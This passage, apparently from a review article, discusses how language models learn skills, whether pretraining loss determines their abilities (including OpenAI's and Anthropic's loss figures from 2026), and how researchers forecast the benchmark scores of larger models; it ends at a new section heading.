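Networks also learn rare skills sooner than the theory predicts. In *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), Ziming Liu, Yizhou Liu, Michaud and colleagues trained a network on two tasks, one ten times as common as the other. The theory predicted that the rare task would take ten times as long to learn, but it took only about twice as long. The network began to learn it quickly just after finishing the common one, which the team calls the Domino effect.

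The proposed explanation involves the optimiser. Plain gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to its effect on the loss, so rare skills get small updates. Adam, the optimiser in these experiments, rescales the updates. A simpler method called SignGD moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, regardless of the size of its effect. Until the network has learned a common skill, that skill determines nearly all the directions. The next skill then determines them, and the network learns it at full speed.

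In the idealised Domino model, every skill takes the same time and the network learns them one by one. This changes the predicted exponents. With α = 0.5:

| | Quantization model | Domino model |
|---|---|---|
| Time to learn the tenth skill, compared with the first | 32 times | 10 times |
| Exponent for model size | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Exponent for training steps | 0.33 | 0.5 |

When Ziming Liu and colleagues repeated the 500-subtask experiment with several settings of Adam, the settings that worked best gave exponents mostly between the two predictions. The exponents also varied with the settings, so skill frequencies alone cannot determine them.

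The Chinchilla experiments allow a similar comparison if we treat the amount of data as a measure of training steps. Given the exponent of 0.34 for model size, the quantization model predicts an exponent of 0.25 for data, and the Domino model predicts 0.34. The comparison is inconclusive because the measured exponent for data depends on the fitting method. Hoffmann and colleagues' estimate of 0.28 is slightly closer to the quantization model's prediction, while the later estimate of 0.37 is closer to the Domino model's.

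Both models also fail if skill frequencies fall as 1/k, as word frequencies roughly do, because they then predict an exponent of zero, meaning no improvement with size. Under the same assumption, a more detailed simulation, in which 1,000 skills had to share fewer than 1,000 parameters, gave an exponent of about 0.34 for model size. That matches the Chinchilla figure, but nobody had predicted it, and the simulated skills were abstract directions in parameter space rather than anything found in text.

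A network may also learn a skill late because that skill depends on others. Ziming Liu and colleagues trained a network to compute the parity of one pair of bits, the parity of another pair, and the parity of all four bits together. The network began to learn the four-bit task as soon as it had mastered both pairs. To test whether this happened only because four-bit parity is harder, the researchers replaced the third task with the parity of four unrelated bits. The network learned that task much later, which is good evidence that in the first experiment it reused what it had learned about the pairs.

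Skills that depend on each other in this way may not be learned in order of frequency. In one of the team's simulations, the rarest of three skills was learned first and the most common last, because each of the other two skills required the one before it.

### Combinations of skills

Most useful abilities combine several skills. With 1,000 skills, there are about 8 trillion sets of five, too many for a corpus of a few trillion tokens to contain an example of each. In 2023, Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal proposed a theory of how models might learn to handle combinations missing from their training data. As Emmy Liu, Kaiser Sun and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, a fall in loss implies that a model is improving at the same rate on single skills and on combinations of them.

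This is surprising because if one failed skill made the whole combination fail, as one wrong token can make a long answer wrong, combined abilities would lag behind single skills and rise steeply later. Nam and colleagues cite a study of image generators in which combined abilities emerged this way.

Arora and Goyal later helped develop Skill-Mix, a test of whether models can combine sets of language skills in new ways. There are too many possible sets for a model to do well merely by remembering examples, so a good score would show that it can combine skills. To test the claim about equal rates, researchers would also have to compare progress on single skills and on combinations as the loss falls.

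### The order in which language models learn skills

Emmy Liu and colleagues followed single and combined skills through training. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, translating a word or naming a country's capital, and 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones together. One composite task turns "run" into "RUNNING", which requires forming "running" and capitalising it. They tested about 20 saved versions of each model. The models had between 410 million and 13 billion parameters, came from several developers and were trained on different mixtures of text.

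The researchers counted a task as learned when accuracy first reached 80%. Models learned copying early, then changes of case, word forms, translation, and finally harder reasoning and composite tasks. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between learning orders averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Tasks that a model never learned all tied for last place, so some of this agreement may come from models failing the same tasks rather than learning the others in the same order.

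The agreement also depends on using a fixed standard of accuracy. When the researchers counted a task as learned once a model reached half of its own best score, the average correlation fell to 0.53. At 80% of the best score, it was 0.50, and for one pair of models only 0.08. Emmy Liu and colleagues point out that a weak model can reach half of a poor score early without being able to do the task. For instance, a model that peaks at 10% accuracy would count as having learned the task at 5%. This is a good reason to prefer the fixed standard, but the stable order then describes when models become competent, not when they start or finish improving.

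In 54 of 76 cases, the model reached 80% on the composite task no earlier than on either of its parts, as expected if models build complex skills from simpler ones. In 19 cases it reached 80% on the composite task before one of the parts, and in 3 before both. A model may therefore not need both steps to do a task that people would solve in two.

The team also tried to predict how accuracy on a composite task would change during training without using that task's own scores. They represented each task by the model's average internal activations as it was about to answer. They estimated the composite task's accuracy curve from the curves of other tasks, giving more weight to tasks with similar activations. Across nine models, the average R² was between 0.68 and 0.84.

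This was a held-out fit rather than a forecast. Emmy Liu and colleagues do not specify which saved version of each model supplied the activations, but they used only prompts that the model answered correctly, so that version must have been able to do the task at least sometimes. To estimate a task's accuracy at a given point in training, they also used the other tasks' scores at that point, so the method could not predict accuracy in advance. Because they excluded tasks whose scores barely changed, most of which stayed near zero, the study cannot provide a false-alarm rate.

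The R² values also need care because they measure whether the predicted and actual curves have a similar shape, not whether the predicted accuracy is at the right level. Most accuracy curves rise during training, so some similarity is easy to achieve. For the smallest Pythia model, predicting composite tasks from simple tasks alone raised R² from 0.68 to 0.72 but increased the average error from about 20 percentage points to 30. Leaving out the other composite tasks made the error larger for all nine models. Composite tasks seem to share something that is not evident from their simple parts, which is a problem for any account that treats each skill as separate.

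### Frequency against prerequisites

The theories differ most clearly when comparing a rare skill that has no prerequisites with a common skill that has several. Suppose the common skill comes up three times as often as the rare one and has three prerequisites, each of which builds on the last. The prerequisites come up as often as the common skill. Each takes one unit of time to learn, as would the common skill once its prerequisites were learned.

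| Assumption | Common skill learned at | Rare skill learned at |
|---|---|---|
| Only frequency matters, as in the quantization model | 1 | 3 |
| Frequency matters, but a skill must wait for its prerequisites | 4 | 3 |
| The network learns one skill at a time, as in the Domino model, and prerequisites come first | 4 | 5 |

Only the second assumption puts the rare skill first. The other two agree on the order but not on the timing.

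Nobody has run this test on a language model, but Minniti and colleagues ran a similar one on small networks. In their theory, the time to learn a skill is proportional to κ/p, where p is the share of examples that need the skill and κ is how hard the skill is to learn given what the network has already learned. Learning the prerequisites lowers κ, but a network can learn a skill without them if the skill comes up often enough.

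In one experiment, networks were trained on pairs of tasks in which the answer to a child task could be worked out from the answer to its parent task. When child tasks appeared 1.1 times as often as parent tasks, the networks learned the child task first in none of 96 comparisons. When child tasks appeared twice as often, that number rose to 7, and when they appeared five times as often, it rose to 73. The tasks were the same each time, so the change in frequency alone reversed the order.

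In a deeper hierarchy of 60 tasks, learning time was almost exactly inversely proportional to frequency, and each extra level increased it by only about 14%. If the same were true in the example above, the common skill would take about 1.5 units, still well before the rare one. At least for these tasks, this favours the quantization model's emphasis on frequency over the idea of strict waiting.

The four-bit parity experiment seems to show the opposite, since learning the pairs first made a large difference. The theory can explain both results if four-bit parity is very hard to learn directly and the tasks in the hierarchy are not. But this explanation is an accommodation unless someone measures κ separately, because researchers who can choose κ after seeing which skill came first can make the formula fit any order. To forecast when a language model will learn a skill, researchers would need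 to know both κ and p before training starts, and so far they have controlled these quantities only in tasks they designed.

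## Whether pretraining loss determines what a model can do

If a model's loss is the sum of many separate contributions, two models can reach the same total in different ways. Suppose one skill helps predict one token in 1,000, and ten rarer skills each help predict one token in 10,000, with no overlap among their tokens. If every skill lowers the loss on its own tokens by the same amount, learning the common skill lowers the average loss exactly as much as learning all ten rare ones. A model with the common skill and a model with the ten rare ones would then have equal losses but quite different abilities.

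Explanations of emergence differ on whether models with the same pretraining loss can have different abilities. If abilities depend only on how well a model compresses text, models with equal loss on the same text should have equal abilities. The original quantization model implies the same, because it assumes that every model learns skills in order of frequency, so the loss determines which skills a model has. The circuit view allows differences, because two networks can predict a text equally well by different internal methods. Theories in which prerequisites or the optimiser can change the order of learning also allow them.

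### Different sizes, equal loss

For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues trained language models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on the same corpus, with the same tokenizer and architecture. They saved versions of each model during training, tested them on twelve benchmarks, and plotted each score against that version's loss. On each benchmark, the points for all three sizes fell on roughly the same curve, so a small model trained for a long time did about as well as a large one trained briefly if their losses were equal.

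Researchers tested models on MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and two sets of school mathematics problems. On all four benchmarks, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss had fallen to about 2.2 nats per token, then rose. This threshold remained when the researchers used continuous scores, so the scoring rule cannot be its only cause. They proposed calling an ability emergent if models with lower loss have it and models with higher loss do not.

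This is good evidence that size has little separate effect once the loss is known, at least over this range. But the three models differed only in size and length of training, so the experiment could not show the effect of changing the data or the training method. Nobody predicted the figure of 2.2 before seeing the curves, and it applies only to that corpus and tokenizer. It is also of limited use as a warning, because the curve is flat until a model crosses the threshold, no matter how close the threshold is.

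### Equal loss, different abilities

Two years earlier, in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Hong Liu and colleagues had found that models with the same pretraining loss could perform differently on later tasks. They used simplified datasets on which a model could reach the lowest possible loss, so differences in loss could not explain the results. Performance on later tasks changed when they kept training after the loss had stopped falling, made the model larger, or changed the training algorithm.

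The better models had reached flatter solutions, meaning that small changes to their parameters barely affected the loss. The researchers proved that the random variation between batches of training examples pushes ordinary training towards flat solutions. Training can therefore keep improving a model even when its loss stays the same.

The two studies compared models at different levels of loss, so their findings may not conflict, even though size mattered at a given loss in only one of them. Hong Liu and colleagues compared models at the floor, where the loss can no longer distinguish one model from another. Language models trained on ordinary text are still above the floor, so their losses are more informative.

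The small grammar models that Zhao and colleagues trained are a starker example. Some learned the correct rule, while others learned a cruder one that fitted the training examples equally well. A defender of the compression view can reply that the training text lacked sentences that distinguish the two rules, and that a broad enough corpus would include them.

That is true in principle, but a rare ability may change the loss far too little to measure. In the earlier example with one sum in every million tokens, learning to add lowered the loss by about 0.000005 nats. If penalties vary from token to token with a standard deviation of 2 nats, an average over a million tokens has a standard error of 0.002 nats, which is 400 times as large. Comparing two models on the same tokens reduces the noise, but seldom by a factor of 400. So even if the compression view is right about perfect measurements,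 models with the same measured loss may still differ in rare abilities.

### Open models at a fixed loss

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured how much finished models differ at the same loss. The data covered 19 reasoning models with open weights, which anyone can download. The models were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranged from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov computed the loss of each base model (the model before post-training) on text newer than anything in the training data, and corrected for differences between tokenizers.

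The measure of ability was the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 on it and GPT-5 about 150. A formula based on the base model's loss and the release date accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). This was about half the overall rate for the best open models, which improved by 13.3 points a year. Two models with the same loss released 18 months apart would differ by about 10 points, half the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

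Release date is a proxy in this formula for everything else that improved over the period, such as reinforcement learning and the ability to make use of longer answers. Loss and date also tend to move together, so their effects can be separated only roughly with 19 models. The estimate changed more when Ivanov used models from a single developer, though 52% stayed within the margin of error. Ivanov acknowledges that the estimate may not hold for the leading closed models.

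None of this contradicts the findings of Du and colleagues, who compared pretrained models before any post-training. Pretraining loss could determine what a pretrained model can do even if it doesn't determine a large part of what a finished product can do.

### OpenAI's figures

The figures OpenAI released in November 2026 extend the question to the largest models. Pachocki regards progress in compression as the key to understanding advances in AI. OpenAI staff have worked with this idea for some time. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes the model's team as joking that "a model is its monorepo loss". The monorepo is the single repository that holds OpenAI's code, which is private, so the team could be confident that no model had seen it in training.

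overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures from the announcement. The middle column converts each into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gave to the correct token.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Model or result that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
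| about 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| about 0.76 | 47% | First groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| about 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further transformative capabilities (a forecast) |

The differences look small for such large changes in ability. The typical probability rose by ten percentage points from GPT-3.5 to the model that produced new mathematics. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, finds it fascinating how well log-perplexity still tracks the performance people perceive.

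The first three rows are accommodations, because everyone knew what the models could do before Pachocki matched abilities to losses. For example, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), the post associates 0.99 with the fluent conversation of the first ChatGPT. Any number that has fallen over the years, such as the number of months left until 2030, can be matched to a list of achievements.

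Comparing the abilities of models with nearly equal losses is a better test. In OpenAI's own series, GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4 at a similar loss. This is consistent with Pachocki's account, since later methods may have drawn out more of what pretraining had already supplied. If so, a loss of 0.91 does not correspond to any particular set of abilities, because what a model can do at that loss depends on how much developers have learned to get out of it.

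### What would refute the forecast

The last row of the table is different because Pachocki published it in November 2026 as an expectation about models still to come. That makes it a forecast, but a very safe one, because it names no task and AI models have lately been gaining abilities so quickly that people would probably call something "transformative" within a year or two whatever the loss was.

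Suppose a sceptic who thinks loss has little to do with abilities still gives a 90% chance that some transformative ability will appear in that period. Even if Pachocki's theory makes this certain, the appearance of such an ability would multiply the odds in the theory's favour by only 1/0.9, or about 1.1. No outcome could disprove OpenAI's other prediction, that an avalanche of advances in pretraining could "conceivably" begin as soon as 2027.

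To make a forecast that could fail, a forecaster would list tasks that models at a loss of 0.76 cannot do, then state which of them a model at 0.68 will do and which it will not, with post-training and computing power per question held fixed. The forecast would be wrong if such a model did no better on the first group than on the second. If models at 0.76 could do the same tasks after more reinforcement learning, that would also count against the importance of the window. OpenAI would have to keep measuring loss with the same code and tokenizer correction. Because the code is private, an outside auditor would need access to it to check the measurement.

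No derivation explains why abilities should arrive in that range and not at 0.73. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026), published eleven weeks before the loss figures, that there was no satisfactory theory of generalization and that large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company. Developers can still forecast loss accurately under those conditions, but to forecast which abilities come with it, they need either the missing theory or a record of successful predictions.

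### How soon a model could reach the window

The time it takes to get from 0.76 to 0.70 depends on which part of OpenAI's record a forecaster extrapolates. Cotra and Denain, who published their analysis at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted one rate to the years before February 2026 and a faster one to the months since. A forecaster could also use the average rate since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, which is about 0.041 a year if OpenAI's best model was at 0.76 in November 2026.

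| Rate of fall | From 0.76 to 0.70 | From 0.76 to 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.022 a year, as before February 2026 | 2.7 years | 3.6 years |
| 0.041 a year, the average since GPT-4 | 1.5 years | 2.0 years |
| 0.156 a year, as since February 2026 | 4.6 months | 6.2 months |

The fast rate is based on well under a year of releases. METR now estimates the acceleration at four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If the fast rate reflects a lasting change in how quickly OpenAI improves its pretraining, a model should reach 0.70 in the spring of 2027.

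Another reading is that improvements had accumulated for years and reached released models together. GPT-4.5 supports this. Released in early 2025, it had a lower loss than the later GPT-5.2, so OpenAI already knew how to train a better predictor than the ones it went on releasing. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5. Part of the steep fall in 2026 was therefore a return to a level OpenAI had already reached with a larger and presumably more expensive model. If so, the fast rate should fade once the accumulated improvements have been released, and the middle row of the table is a better guide.

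The choice of test may also explain some of the fall. The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that newer models train on more code, which would lower their loss on OpenAI's codebase. Ivanov found that open models' losses on code, web pages and other text correlated strongly, and that the choice of text hardly changed the results. This makes the objection less worrying, but it is not direct evidence about OpenAI's training data, which may have shifted towards code more sharply than other developers' data did.

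In December 2026 Anthropic published the losses of its own models since the first Claude in 2023. Anthropic and OpenAI use different test data, so only the slopes of their loss curves are comparable. Techkoll reports that METR judges Anthropic's loss to have also fallen faster in 2026, but finds the change less clear than OpenAI's. METR attributes this partly to the earlier years, when Anthropic's loss kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. A shared breakthrough in pretraining should have changed both slopes in a similar way. The difference is consistent with OpenAI catching up on improvements it had put off, although two companies are too few to settle the question.

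### Why capability indices show no matching break

If loss largely determined abilities, a sudden change in how fast it falls should show up in measures of ability. Neither ECI nor METR's index, MCI, shows a break in early 2026. METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest a reason in a note of 5 December 2026, which Techkoll summarises. Models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example by reasoning at length before answering, and both indices let models use many tokens. Getting better at this could have raised scores while the loss barely changed, and the relative contributions of lower loss and better token use may have changed over time. METR describes such notes as unfinished and less thoroughly reviewed than its reports.

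Suppose an index rises by 15 points a year throughout, and that before 2026 falling loss contributed 2 of those points each year and better use of tokens contributed 13. At seven times the rate, falling loss would contribute 14 points, leaving 1 for better use of tokens. Progress in using tokens would have had to nearly stop just as pretraining sped up. That could happen if OpenAI moved people and computing power from that work to pretraining, but otherwise it would be an odd coincidence. Alternatively, falling loss may have contributed only half a point a year at first and 3.5 points later. The change could then be hard to distinguish from noise, but loss would matter much less to these scores than Pachocki's argument implies.

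Limiting the number of output tokens would help test the explanation. If it is right, models that have to answer immediately should show a break in 2026. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki wrote that better pretraining had made models much smarter even when they wrote out no reasoning. This fits the explanation, but the essay gives no figures for it, so it cannot show when the improvement began.

OpenAI's record also contains the opposite mismatch, a break in abilities without one in loss, and this one came first. According to the blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the ECI scores of OpenAI's best models began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models. The loss of the company's models was nearly flat at the time.

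Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. METR estimates a 1.9-fold acceleration on AECI, Anthropic's own capability index, and thinks AI's help with development probably drove much of it. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence for this. nostalgebraist suspects a simpler cause, that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning a year after OpenAI did. This would explain why each company had a single speed-up of about the same size. The explanation is after the fact, but it could be tested on a third developer whose date of adoption is known.

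Epoch AI found the two- to threefold speed-up with reasoning models on measures that focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works best. Abilities that are harder to check may have stayed closer to what we would expect from pretraining loss.

### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic published its loss curve along with a reply to Pachocki by Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 work on scaling laws. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool and says that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Loss has an advantage as a measure of pretraining because it does not depend on reinforcement learning, but this is also the source of Kaplan's main objection to it, since large-scale reinforcement learning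 brought big gains in capability with almost no change in loss.

oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the examples from the reply. The capability scores are on AECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss on OpenAI's code | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but their scores differ by 15.5 points. GPT-4o and o3 differ by 22 points in score and 0.002 in loss. The score gaps are smaller among Anthropic's models, with Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scoring 130, 133 and 140 at almost identical losses.

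Loss still matters in these figures. GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model, had a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and scored 10 points higher. But o3 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 despite having a higher loss, so ranking the four models by loss would put the most capable one second. The comparison also understates what GPT-4.5 might have done, because o1 and o3 were trained to reason with reinforcement learning and could use far more tokens per answer.

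Pachocki had proposed limiting AI development based on loss. Kaplan objects that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning and depends on how a developer sets up the training and formats the test, so a developer can change it without changing what the model can do. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could otherwise be arbitrarily capable. A limit on loss would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous.

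A capable model can be made to look like a poor predictor, but it is much harder to get a low loss on private, unseen text without the model having learned a good deal. A low loss is therefore stronger evidence that a model has abilities than a high loss is that it lacks them. Anthropic's latest results are consistent with this. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that an unreleased model from November 2026 had a sharply lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model.

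Kaplan's examples do not refute Pachocki's version of the compression view. Reinforcement learning may only bring out abilities that models gained in pretraining, in which case models with equal losses should respond to it equally well. Researchers could test this by giving identical reinforcement learning to several pretrained models that have the same loss but different training data and architectures. If the compression view is right, the models should end up with similar abilities. If abilities depend on which circuits or skills a network happened to form, the models' abilities should differ, most of all on tasks that were rare in the training text.

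## Whether abilities of larger models can be forecast before training

Before a developer trains its largest model, the only evidence of what it will do comes from other models, most of them smaller. Researchers have used this evidence to forecast test scores as well as loss, sometimes successfully. Nearly all the successes came from fitting curves, and the explanations of emergence contributed little.

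### The GPT-4 forecasts

The best-known forecasts appear in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on its internal codebase from models trained in the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The formula was

L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is training compute, c is the floor, and b is negative, so the loss falls as compute grows. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using any results from it, and the final loss matched closely.

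OpenAI also predicted scores on HumanEval, a test that asks for short Python functions. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. Because larger models sometimes do worse on a single problem, OpenAI averaged over groups of problems and fitted

average of −log(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average is 2.4 for a model trained with a thousandth of the final compute, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of 9%. If k is 0.1, a thousandfold increase in compute halves the average to 1.2, so the forecast for the large model is a typical pass rate of 30%.

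OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It registered its forecasts before GPT-4's training ended, using only information from before training began and models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the others were nearly as good. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

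A thousandfold lead is impressive, but OpenAI announced the forecasts and the results together, so outsiders have only its word that the forecasts came first. The method also required every model in the fit to solve each problem at least once in many attempts, so it covered only abilities that small models already had to a slight degree. It gave no forecast for the 15 hardest problems, where an ability was most likely to be missing.

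The formula has the same shape as the scoring view's formula for exact-match accuracy, but OpenAI did not derive it from that view. OpenAI reported the relationship as an empirical finding and fitted both constants to the data.

The same report describes a case where extrapolation would have failed. Larger models had been doing worse on Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by how it turned out. A curve fitted to their scores would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI said that some capabilities remained hard to predict, and that it planned to register forecasts for a range of them before future large training runs.

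### From compute to loss to score

Many later forecasts have two stages. Researchers train a "ladder" of small models of increasing size and fit a power law that predicts loss from compute, often the loss on a benchmark's correct answers. They then fit a second curve that predicts accuracy from loss, and use the two together to predict the score of a model they have not trained. Predicting loss first helps because loss can keep improving while accuracy is still at the level of guessing.

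The second curve is usually a sigmoid, which is S-shaped. In its simplest form, ignoring lucky guesses, it is

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^((L − L₀)/s))

where L₀ is the loss at which accuracy reaches 50% and s sets how gradual the rise is. Suppose L₀ is 0.80 and s is 0.02. If the forecast loss is 0.80, the forecast accuracy is 50%. But if the true loss turns out to be 0.82, the true accuracy is 27%, and if it is 0.78, the accuracy is 73%. An error of 2.5% in the loss has moved the score by 23 percentage points.

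*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) reports this problem. The researchers applied the two-stage method to Delphi, a ladder of models with ten compute budgets. The sigmoid fitted well, but when they held out enough of the larger models, the loss forecasts became inaccurate, and so did the accuracy forecasts based on them. They were using the method as a baseline, so they had no particular reason to optimize it.

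In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied how far loss can be extrapolated from very small models. They fitted a formula to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with 268 million. Success depended mostly on how thoroughly they tuned settings such as the learning rate. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could not see a scaling law. With 64 combinations the law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it extrapolated accurately.

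Small models need a thorough search for good settings because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, about 8% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28% at 134 million. Earlier researchers who found small models too erratic to be useful may have tuned them too little. A thorough search is practical because training a single model with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 training runs with 4 million parameters.

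Even with good tuning, the formula had a limited range. When Lourie and colleagues estimated it from separate samples of runs, the results agreed near the data and drifted apart further out, mainly because the estimates of the floor varied so much. Two invented curves show how this happens:

| Model size, relative to the smallest (x) | Loss = 1 + x^(−0.2) | Loss = 0.5 + 1.5·x^(−0.123) |
|---|---|---|
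| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 1.81 |
| 10 | 1.63 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1.25 | 1.14 |

Over a tenfold range of model sizes, the curves differ by at most about 0.01, which ordinary noise would hide. At 1,000 times the smallest size, they differ by 0.11. An error less than a fifth as large moved the accuracy forecast from 50% to 27%.

The uncertain floor also affected a choice between two designs. Lourie and colleagues compared transformers that normalise their activations before each main step with those that do so afterwards. Normalising afterwards seemed to win eventually if each design had its own floor, but normalising beforehand stayed ahead if they shared one. They preferred normalising beforehand because it did better close to the observed data and was easier to tune. The field had already settled on that design, so the comparison was a check against a known result.

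OpenAI extrapolated loss much further with GPT-4, to 10,000 times the compute. That is about 100 times the parameters if it scaled parameters and data in equal proportion. Long extrapolations of loss can therefore work, at least for a developer that can afford a wide range of well-tuned runs.

### Tasks that do not follow the curve

The second stage assumes that accuracy depends on loss in a simple and stable way. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked this on 46 tasks from an earlier study in which models' overall scores had roughly followed the fitted curves. Only 18 tasks (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and fell, were very noisy, showed no trend, or stayed flat before jumping.

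The 39% describes how well one kind of curve fits existing results, not how often forecasts succeed. Tasks that stayed flat and then jumped counted as irregular, although a sigmoid might fit some of them. A different set of models would probably give a different figure. Accuracy on a test of common-sense questions rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which used more answer choices and differed in other ways. Results on BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading test, seemed to show no trend in the second study, but only because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

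The text used to measure loss also matters. The researchers compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On a conversational question-answering test, models trained on RedPajama seemed to score better at the same loss when the researchers measured loss on C4, but models trained on C4 seemed to score better when they measured it on computer code. A forecaster who tried only one measure could be confidently wrong about which training data to use.

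Lourie and colleagues conclude that a forecaster has to establish that a task scales predictably before relying on a curve. This is sensible advice for tasks where models already show some progress, but it does not help with an ability that no model has yet, because there is no curve to check.

Multiple-choice tests pose a particular problem for forecasting because the score depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the correct one. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that fluctuations in the wrong options' probabilities do not cancel out over many questions.

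Suppose a model assigns 40% probability to the correct option on every question of a four-option multiple-choice test. If it divides the other 60% equally among the three wrong options, each gets 20% and the model answers every question correctly. If it puts the whole 60% on one wrong option, it answers every question incorrectly. The wrong options average 20% in both cases, so a forecast of that average cannot distinguish a perfect score from zero.

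Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability a model assigns to each wrong option on each question. The probabilities of correct and wrong options tend to rise together as models grow, which gives forecasters some regularity to use. But for any given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude, and nobody knows whether such detailed forecasts are possible.

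For other kinds of test, the difficulty is finding a loss to use. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) notes that ladders have done well on tests where the model ranks options, because the probability of the correct option is an obvious intermediate measure. When a model has to write a working program, many answers are correct, so it is unclear which probability to track.

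### Forecasting one test from others

Few researchers can afford to train a series of models of increasing size. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) instead used models that others had already released. They began with the scores of 77 pretrained models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming.

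They then applied principal component analysis, a way to find a few weighted averages that capture most of the differences in a table of numbers. Three such averages accounted for about 97% of the variation in scores, and the first alone for nearly 80%. The first is roughly overall ability, the second emphasises mathematics and coding, and the third mostly reflects programming.

Within each family, these measures rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

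S = θ · log C + ν

S stands for the three measures, and the constants θ and ν differ between families because some get more ability from the same compute. The final step links S to the score on a harder test, with constants β and α that are the same for every family:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β·S + α)))

This explains why a plot of scores against compute can look chaotic when it includes several model families. One family may need ten times as much compute as another to reach the same S, but the formula gives both the same score at that S.

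Ruan and colleagues fitted the last formula to 47 models with no more training compute than Meta's Llama 2 7B and tested it on 30 with more. They chose four BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The formula predicted the larger models' scores much better than training compute did, often from models that were only slightly better than chance. (For the two arithmetic tasks, they had to use even weaker models, because many of the original 47 had nearly perfect scores.)

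"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance", published in May 2024, gave fitted formulas and a plan to test them four months later on models released in the meantime. By September there were 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B, which was far larger than any model used to fit the formulas, and the forecasts were accurate. Few other forecasts of model scores have been published before the models came out.

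However, the forecasts were conditional on a model's scores on the standard tests. To predict how Llama 3.1 would do on word unscrambling, the formula needs those scores, which exist only once Meta has trained the model. Ruan and colleagues therefore registered a claim about how scores on different tests are related. They later clarified that the predictions depend on benchmark scores, not compute. To forecast a model before training, they would also need θ and ν for its family, which nobody has for a new training method.

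They had more limited evidence about agents, systems in which a model takes a series of actions to complete a task. They held out GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one collection of agent tasks and only GPT-4 on another, and predicted the scores accurately from much weaker models. Both predictions depended heavily on programming scores. One or two held-out models make a small test, but the result suggests that a developer can use tests that are easy to run to estimate how a new model will perform as an agent, before building the tools to try it.

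### Fine-tuning to reveal an ability early

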